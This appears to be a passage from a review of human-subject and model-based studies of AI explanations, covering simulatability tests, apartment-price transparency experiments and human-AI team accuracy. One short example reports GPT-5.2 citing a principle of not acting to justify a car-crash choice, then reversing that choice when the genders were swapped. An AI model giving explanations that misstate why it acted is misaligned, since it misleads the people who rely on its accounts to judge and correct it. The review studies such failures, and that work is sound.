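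They also gave the test to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, far more than the volunteers gained. Some of this gain may have come from the models declining to answer less often. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of follow-up questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that unanswered questions counted as errors. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Random guesses would match 50% of the time, so a language model is a poor stand-in for the volunteers here.

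### When a language model takes the test

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, but on a much larger scale. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer for a similar case from the same dataset, which differed in at most two features for most of the tasks. Using real cases avoids implausible edits like the one to the film review. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

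NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

*Normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% gives an NSG of 0.25. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, which corresponds to gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

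In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and the explanation it gave was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A predictor can also benefit from an explanation without learning anything about the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage of text. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning on one question raised the share of exactly correct predictions on another by 18 to 24 points. But Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting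 the other two models, so most of the help came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the office in the question never appeared in the passage, which any careful reader could have noticed.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can often predict a text classifier's outputs without an explanation. The classifiers included one that guesses people's professions from short biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's study, each classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Even with balanced items, a language model can score well without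 an explanation if it tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. For the class "dentist", one method's explanation listed "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods got the same average score, 0.712, on the task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. The clearest gains came on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' scores without explanations were lower.

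An earlier study tried to force simulators to use the explanations by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues found that this brings back answer leakage. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by pairing "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it outscored every real method because the simulator could use it to work out what each label meant. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

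The most demanding of these tests used a much stronger predictor, Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder that listed the active features with a short description of each.

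None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, and two other predictors gave similar results. The tools usually picked up both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour being predicted, but they rarely connected the two. One tool writes free-form descriptions of the activity, and an automated check found that these descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A feature can therefore have a clear description and still not help anyone predict what the model will do.

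Karvonen and colleagues did not test people, who might have gained more from the tools. In Hong and Roth's experiment with yes-or-no questions, the weaker language model benefited about twice as much from explanations as the stronger one, which could predict many of the answers without them.

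## The apartment-price experiments: transparency and the detection of errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's outputs also use the model well, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for each experiment, putting them on public record before collecting any data.

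### One model shown four ways

Participants saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature it uses by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the products. One version used only bathrooms and square footage, and the other used all eight features. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only which features the model used and what price it predicted. These two differences produced four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

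The predictions were the same in all four conditions. The researchers gave both versions of the model the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, then picked apartments for which the two predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Only the presentation varied, so it must have caused any difference in behaviour beyond chance.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. They saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. They were then tested on twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Ten of the test apartments were ordinary, and two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The two unusual apartments always came last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

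### Working through one apartment

The two-feature model used this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers invented the twelfth apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000, so the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that the apartment barely had room for.

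Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, sees that it predicts $1.5 million, and estimates the price at $1.3 million. If m is the model's prediction, u_m her guess at it and u_a her own estimate, then:

simulation error = |m − u_m| = $300,000

deviation = |m − u_a| = $200,000

On ordinary apartments, a small deviation from the model's price is good, because the model was more accurate than the participants. On the twelfth apartment, a small deviation means that the participant has largely accepted a bad price, which is a form of over-reliance. The researchers describe participants who deviate a lot on this apartment as detecting and correcting the model's mistake, but don't claim that these participants know why the model made it.

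A third measure, *weight of advice*, requires an estimate from before the participant sees the model's prediction (u_1) and another from afterwards (u_2):

weight of advice = |u_2 − u_1| / |m − u_1|

Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.5 million has gone halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Someone who starts at $1.2 million and stays there has a weight of 0. Both have a deviation of $300,000, although only the first took any advice.

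### Easier to predict, harder to correct

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| What participants saw | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error against the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
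| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, the visible two-feature model was the easiest to simulate. But the visible eight-feature model was the hardest, so seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. Even $132,000 is a large error for people who could see the formula. Rounding could add at most about $50,000 to the error of anyone who did the arithmetic, so many participants must have been estimating by eye.

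The researchers had also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but the deviations were almost the same, at $155,000 and $151,000 respectively. These models differ in both the number of features and whether the coefficients are visible. In the table, deviations were slightly smaller with two features than with eight, though that difference could be due to chance. They were about $12,000 larger with visible coefficients than with hidden ones, a statistically significant difference, but the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. If anything, transparency made people a little less willing to follow the model on ordinary apartments.

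Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely. Its average error on these apartments was about $180,000, less than that of any group. Having a model helped a great deal, since people without one were off by $331,000, but how the researchers presented it made little difference.

On the twelfth apartment, all four groups with a model gave higher and worse estimates than the group without one, probably because they *anchored* on the model's price, starting from it and adjusting too little. Participants who saw the coefficients deviated less from the inflated price than those who didn't. The reported statistics imply a modest gap between them of a little under $40,000 on a $1.5 million prediction, or about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. The researchers had preregistered only that the groups would differ, but they had privately expected transparency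 to help.

The results for the eleventh apartment are less clear. It was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. (The eight-feature model's price was about $90,000 lower, which makes this apartment the exception mentioned above.) Deviations did not differ significantly between the groups, yet participants who saw coefficients gave estimates further from the true price, possibly because deviation ignores direction. A participant who guesses $200,000 above the model's inflated price gets the same score as one who guesses $200,000 below it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers switched to the signed difference, u_a − m, which avoids this problem.

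Participants with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Cheaper apartments, and a guess made first

People who don't live in New York may have little idea what an apartment there should cost, which could make them slow to question a high price. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore divided the prices by ten, to match typical American home prices, and recruited 750 new workers. The visible two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, and people again followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model. This time the researchers had predicted that visible coefficients would make people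 worse at correcting the price of the twelfth apartment, and they did, by about a third of a standard deviation, a larger gap than before.

The third experiment, with 1,000 workers, measured weight of advice. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there would be a model. Then, for each apartment, they saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction and gave a final estimate.

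The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because of a problem in a pilot study. Pilot participants had given a first estimate, seen the model's prediction and revised their answer before moving on to the next apartment. Those with the visible two-feature model soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, before seeing them. They had apparently learned how much the model added for a bathroom and begun to use that figure themselves. That may be a benefit of a simple, visible model, but it would have made weight of advice impossible to compare between groups.

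Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Another group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert", which made no difference to how closely people followed the predictions. Unexpectedly, visible coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting predictions for the unusual apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who have to price an apartment on their own are more likely to notice its third bathroom, before any coefficients can distract them. Participants may also anchor on the number on the screen. In the first two experiments, that number was their guess at the model's prediction, and people who could simulate the model well had guessed high. In the third, it was their own first estimate of the price. The third experiment also changed the practice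 round to three apartments with no model, so its participants had not seen the model's record before they used it.

### Pointing out the unusual apartment

The fourth experiment tested the idea that people had failed to notice the odd layout. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model, with the coefficients either visible or hidden. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so nobody could anchor on that guess. Half of the participants also saw a red warning on the unusual apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and should be taken into account.

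There were two such apartments, with an ordinary one in between. One was the three-bathroom apartment described earlier. The other also had three bathrooms, in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million.

Without the warning, visible coefficients again led people to correct the price less, by about a third of a standard deviation for both apartments. Nobody had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, people corrected the prices more, and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant.

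The warning worked more clearly for one apartment than for the other. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the difference between participants who saw the coefficients and those who didn't almost vanished. For the smaller apartment, the observed difference shrank by about half, but the reported statistics don't establish whether this was a real reduction, because a difference can be significant in one group and not in another yet be similar in size in both.

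### How good is the overload explanation?

The researchers attribute the effect to *information overload*. They think people miss the third bathroom because the coefficients draw attention away from the apartment. This explanation fits the fourth experiment and also the third, where people studied the apartments before they saw any coefficients. The researchers also note that the visible eight-feature model, which displayed the most numbers, gave the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. However, they noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and the differences in accuracy were small.

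Information overload explains the results for the unusual apartments less well. If too many numbers were the problem, eight visible coefficients should have been clearly worse than two. But the first experiment found no significant effect of the number of features on how people handled the twelfth apartment, and the researchers left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment because they had seen no strong effect on error detection. Two coefficients and a subtraction are also little information to process.

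Alternatively, participants may have seen the third bathroom but accepted the model's price for it. People who saw that the model valued each bathroom at $350,000 had a reason for the high total, whereas people who saw only the total had to find their own. The warning doesn't rule this out, because it not only drew attention to the layout but also told people to take it into account, which they could easily read as a hint that the model had not. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had, but they did not measure what people had noticed.

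There is good evidence that showing people a model's coefficients can make them correct its mistakes less. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments, and the researchers have a plausible explanation for the exception. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them. Their data give some support to the first two, but they did not test the third.

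### What three apartments can show

All of the evidence on mistakes comes from three apartments with too many bathrooms, a feature the model overvalues. With thousands of participants, the experiments estimate precisely how people respond to these apartments, but they provide little evidence about how people would respond to other mistakes. Visible coefficients might help with a mistake that is obvious from the formula, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign. Two of the three apartments were invented and have no true price, so the researchers had to rely on common sense to judge that the model's price was too high. That judgment seems safe for an apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

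The participants were lay people who received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, depending on the experiment, with no bonus for accuracy. They therefore had little reason to work through a formula or look hard for anything odd, whereas an estate agent with money at stake might do both. The model was also very simple. It was a linear regression, which its coefficients describe completely and exactly, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for the results. But the results may not carry over to a heatmap or a written explanation of a neural network.

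Participants who used the two-feature model also had information that the model did not use, such as the number of bedrooms. Decision researchers call this the *broken leg problem*, after the example of a model that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema. However good the model is, its prediction should be ignored if the person has just broken a leg. Many real users also have information that their model does not use, but some participants may have distrusted a model that left out six of the eight features on the screen. In the eight-feature model, the coefficient for total rooms was negative, which may have looked like an error.

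Transparency did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the unusual apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a black box. A visible formula may therefore be more useful to someone looking for a model's weaknesses than to someone pricing one apartment after another.

### Longer rules and new concepts

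The apartment experiments varied complexity only through the number of features, which was two or eight. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of complexity. They used *decision sets*, which are lists of if-then rules, and wrote the rules by hand to control each property separately. So that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, the rules concerned either the food preferences of aliens or the medicines that aliens should take. For example, a rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is calm, or when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

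Mechanical Turk workers answered three kinds of question. They chose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules (simulation), checked whether a suggested one fitted (verification), or decided whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed (counterfactual). The researchers measured accuracy, response time and how hard people found each explanation to use. They varied three properties of the rules:

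- **Length.** There were 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome.
- **New concepts.** The rules used 1, 3 or 5 recurring combinations of conditions. These were either written out each time or defined once and then referred to by name.
- **Repetition.** The facts about the alien appeared in the rules between 2 and 5 times.

Each new concept slowed people down by about six seconds, the largest effect. Each extra rule added about one second, but this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Repetition had no clear effect. The published version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), gives the same ranking and recommends that designers use it to decide which kinds of complexity to limit first.

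People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used named concepts than when the same conditions were written out in full. One might expect names to help, since psychologists have long known that people remember "CIAFBINSA" more easily as CIA, FBI and NSA. Lage and colleagues suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan, because readers had to look up each definition.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the design made such an effect hard to find. The researchers told workers to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 recruits and removed many of the people whom complex rules would have confused. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports similar experiments, also found slower answers but little change in accuracy.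 It raises the possibility that complexity sometimes makes people think more slowly and carefully.

The kind of question affected performance at least as much as the rules did. Participants took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions and made more errors on them, even though the rules were equally complex. A study that asked only simulation questions would have made the same rules look easier to use.

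These experiments can't show whether complexity hides a model's mistakes, because the rules defined the aliens' preferences and so couldn't be wrong about them. They do show that complexity slows people down. Workers who were screened and told to be accurate took the extra time, whereas participants in the apartment experiments could glance at the formula and move on.

Workers mostly rated explanations as harder to use when those explanations led to slower responses. People may be good judges of which explanations are easy to use. But Lage and colleagues point out that crowdworkers also earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may have preferred the explanations that let them earn more.

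## From proxy tasks to decisions made with an AI adviser

In simulation tests, people predict a model's output. Someone with an AI adviser usually wants help with a different question, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Predicting the model is then a *proxy task*, a simplified task that stands in for the real one. The apartment-price experiments gave one reason to doubt that it is a good substitute, because the model that people predicted best was not the one whose mistakes they caught best. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the real one, using the same pictures and nearly the same explanations.

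### Predicting the AI's answer and giving one's own

Mechanical Turk workers saw 24 photographs of plates of food, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI also answered each question and explained its answer in one of two ways. An *inductive* explanation showed four photographs of plates the AI had classed as similar and left the worker to draw the conclusion. A *deductive* explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

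The researchers designed the AI to be wrong about six of the 24 plates. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar plates revealed the mistake. In another it listed avocados and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

In the proxy task, 183 workers saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 workers gave their own answers. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with one kind of explanation in the first half and the other kind in the second half. Another 19 saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and 18 had no AI.

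| | Similar plates (inductive) | Ingredient list (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: would prefer this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
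| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

From the proxy task alone, a researcher would conclude that the two kinds of explanation are equally informative and that people prefer the similar plates. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted the AI more when it gave them, but they caught fewer of its mistakes with these lists. So ratings from the proxy task didn't predict those from the real task, which in turn didn't predict who would overrule a wrong answer.

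The differences in trust are small, at most a quarter of a point, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. The accuracy results contradict the proxy task less than the ratings do. With the AI right on 75% of the plates, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredient lists. This is close to the tie that the proxy task predicted, but the proxy task did not predict the 15-point difference in how often people corrected the AI.

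Workers could also have scored well on the proxy task without using the explanations. The true fat content was on the screen, so a worker who always gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, assuming that its six errors all produced wrong answers. The workers actually matched it 64% of the time. Hase and Bansal's balanced test items avoid this problem.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal in ratings to how closely people had to study the explanations. In the proxy task, people answer questions about the AI, so they have to study the explanation, and they prefer the kind that takes less thought. Workers rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). In the real task, they could answer without studying the explanation. The researchers suspect that many accepted the AI's answer because checking the lists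 was too much trouble, and that some took the lists as a sign that the AI was competent.

Their third study fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as the proxy workers had, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. But nobody measured attention, for example by timing how long people looked at an explanation. The two online experiments differed in other ways, including pay ($2 for the proxy task and $5 for the real one), so attention is a plausible but unproven cause.

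### When a person and an AI do better together

Workers without an AI were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw the AI's answers were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Explanations seem to have helped, but a worker who accepted every AI answer without reading anything would have scored 75%. The evidence that explanations helped is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test seems to have counted some 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

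Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Whether they achieve it depends on how often the person accepts right and wrong advice. Take a two-choice task and an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the person accepts a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice, then

team accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

The second term is there because rejecting a wrong answer in a two-choice task leaves only the right one. The team beats the AI when this exceeds 0.8, which rearranges to

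(1 − b) > 4(1 − a)

To do better than an AI that is right 80% of the time, the person has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate of right advice, because there is four times as much right advice to reject by mistake. For an AI with accuracy p, the ratio of the two rates must exceed p/(1 − p), which is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The team scores 0.72 + 0.08 = 80%, the same as the AI, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, and people are four times as likely to reject wrong advice (40%) as right advice (10%). Now suppose an explanation makes the AI more convincing, so that people accept 95% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice. The team then scores 0.76 + 0.03 = 79%. Out of 100 decisions, people gain four by accepting more right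 advice and lose five by accepting more wrong advice.

With a more accurate AI, the same change in behaviour looks like an improvement:

| Advice accepted | AI 80% accurate | AI 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of right, 60% of wrong | 80% | 87.5% |
| 95% of right, 85% of wrong | 79% | 91% |

In the right-hand column, the explanation raises accuracy by 3.5 points only because it makes people less critical of an AI that is nearly always right. Their accuracy would be even higher if they accepted all of the AI's advice without evaluating it.

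The food experiment fell just short of the threshold. Its AI was 75% accurate, so people had to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice. With similar plates, they rejected 63% of the wrong advice and 22% of the right advice, a ratio of 2.9. With ingredient lists, the ratio was 2.5.

### Matching the AI to the people

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier evidence for explanations came almost entirely from studies where the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. In another, people guessed whether someone had a high income with 65% accuracy alone and 73% with help, while the AI scored 75%. These studies show that people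 do better with a good adviser, but not that explanations help them judge its advice, because accepting every AI answer would have raised accuracy even more. They also leave little room for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, because a much less accurate person may make all of the AI's mistakes and others too.

Bansal and colleagues measured how accurately unaided workers judged beer reviews and book reviews and answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam, then chose items on which the AI was about as accurate. They used 50 reviews of each kind, with the AI right on 84%, and 20 exam questions, with the AI right on 65%. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers and paid them for each correct answer, plus a bonus for exceeding the AI's accuracy.

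The choice of comparison group mattered as much as the matching. Workers in that group saw the AI's answer and its *confidence*, the probability it gave to that answer. Other groups also saw explanations. On the reviews, these highlighted either the words that most supported the AI's answer or the words for and against it. An *adaptive* version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. For some groups, one of the researchers picked the highlights by hand, to test whether higher-quality explanations would help more. On the exam questions, the explanations were short written arguments.

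On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scored 89%. This complementary performance appeared in all three tasks, but explanations did not increase it. Workers who also saw the highlighted words scored 88% on the beer reviews, and no kind of explanation did significantly better than confidence alone on any task. This null result is more informative than most because the estimates are fairly precise. With about 100 workers in each group and a spread of only 5 or 6 points between workers, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points, so a gain of more than a point on the beer reviews is unlikely. Handpicked highlights did no better than automatic ones, so poor explanations are probably not the reason for the null result.

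The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and exam questions, workers who saw the case for the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of its advice in both situations, as in the worked example. On the book reviews, however, the highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to see, so workers learned to rely on it less.

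The adaptive explanations came closest to what an adviser should do. Workers agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. A worker who doubts the AI benefits only if she then finds the right answer herself, and she still gets no warning of the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

People liked the explanations more than the accuracy results justify. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw handpicked adaptive highlights said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The highlights may have saved some of them time, since about three in ten of the workers who mentioned using them said they did so to read faster, but Bansal and colleagues scored accuracy, not speed.

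### Explanations with random content

None of these workers saw a placebo explanation, so the results can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included a placebo in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, which used a task partway between choosing a model and taking its advice. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. Both had to price listings in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

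Workers saw a bar chart of each model's most important features. For some groups, the bars showed the coefficients of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso regression). For others, they came from applying SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, to a more complex model. For the placebo group, the bars showed random numbers. Half of the workers saw models with 19 features, and the other half saw models with eight additional features, many of which were zero for any given listing.

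| Bars in the chart | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People shown random bars should have scored 50%, but with 27 features they scored 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues think that workers who learned nothing from the bars probably chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in question. The screen showed both models' errors, though the instructions told workers not to rely on them. Choosing this way gave the right answer in 6 of the 10 trials with 27 features and in 5 of the 10 with 19.

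The placebo changes how the other rows should be read. With 27 features, SHAP seems to beat guessing by almost 20 points, but it beat the random bars by only 9. Ridge regression, which many researchers consider inherently interpretable, did 13 points worse than the random bars, so real information about the model apparently led people away from a more useful cue. With 19 features, ridge regression did best. Dinu and colleagues conclude that feature attributions were marginally useful for this task, and that an explanation can be worse than none.

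### What the averages show

A single experiment's result may depend on the choice of task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine accuracy, error and quality scores, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

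On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The experiments therefore found no complementary performance on average.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AIs. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong about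 it.

Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. The three researchers infer that these factors don't affect performance and recommend that others study them less. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. They compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these differed in many other ways, so they could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The randomised comparison by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence, though it covers only three tasks.

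The pooled experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because the others had not tested the AI alone.

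In this analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Blind trust in a strong AI would also raise that measure, so the result does not necessarily reverse the earlier finding. The abstract and results do not mention a similar link between explanations and complementary performance. The analysis is also exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors tested. The researchers who built the system checked the AI agents' work themselves, on 30 papers at each stage.

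### Explanations that people can check

Some experiments did find that explanations led to complementary performance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the explanations in these experiments all let people check the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, and they think this seldom helps people make a single decision.

Their main example is a maze. The AI says that there is a way through, and the person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. If the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a reliable encyclopedia, she can confirm the answer by reading the sentence. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed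 me", she can't confirm the answer from the highlight alone, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

An explanation that lets people check an AI's answer can make even an inaccurate adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. She is 80% accurate alone and can tell from the explanation whenever the AI is right, so she accepts those answers and does the rest herself. Her accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. In the terms used earlier, checking raises a to 1 and lowers b to 0, so any adviser that is ever right where she would be wrong improves her accuracy.

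Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer, and the person and AI together didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow checking, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the team did well but would have done so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after they knew the results. Bansal and colleagues list one of the five successes, a quiz experiment, as a failure in a paper that Fok and Weld co-wrote.

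In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice and test this idea by experiment. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may as well accept the AI's answer. That would account for many of the null results. When an explanation lists a meal's ingredients, for instance, guessing the fat in each one is hardly easier than guessing the fat in the whole meal.

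Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. When the maze was harder, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. In other experiments, over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow, and also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

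These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people can't help trusting an AI that explains itself. They also suggest that an experiment with a flat fee and a tedious explanation will overstate how much people over-rely on AI. Fok and Weld doubt that many real tasks resemble mazes, where an explanation can prove that the AI's answer is right. No explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and depends partly on chance. Even in a maze, a failed explanation doesn't prove the answer wrong, since a path that runs into a wall doesn't rule out another way through.

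Another approach is to get people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

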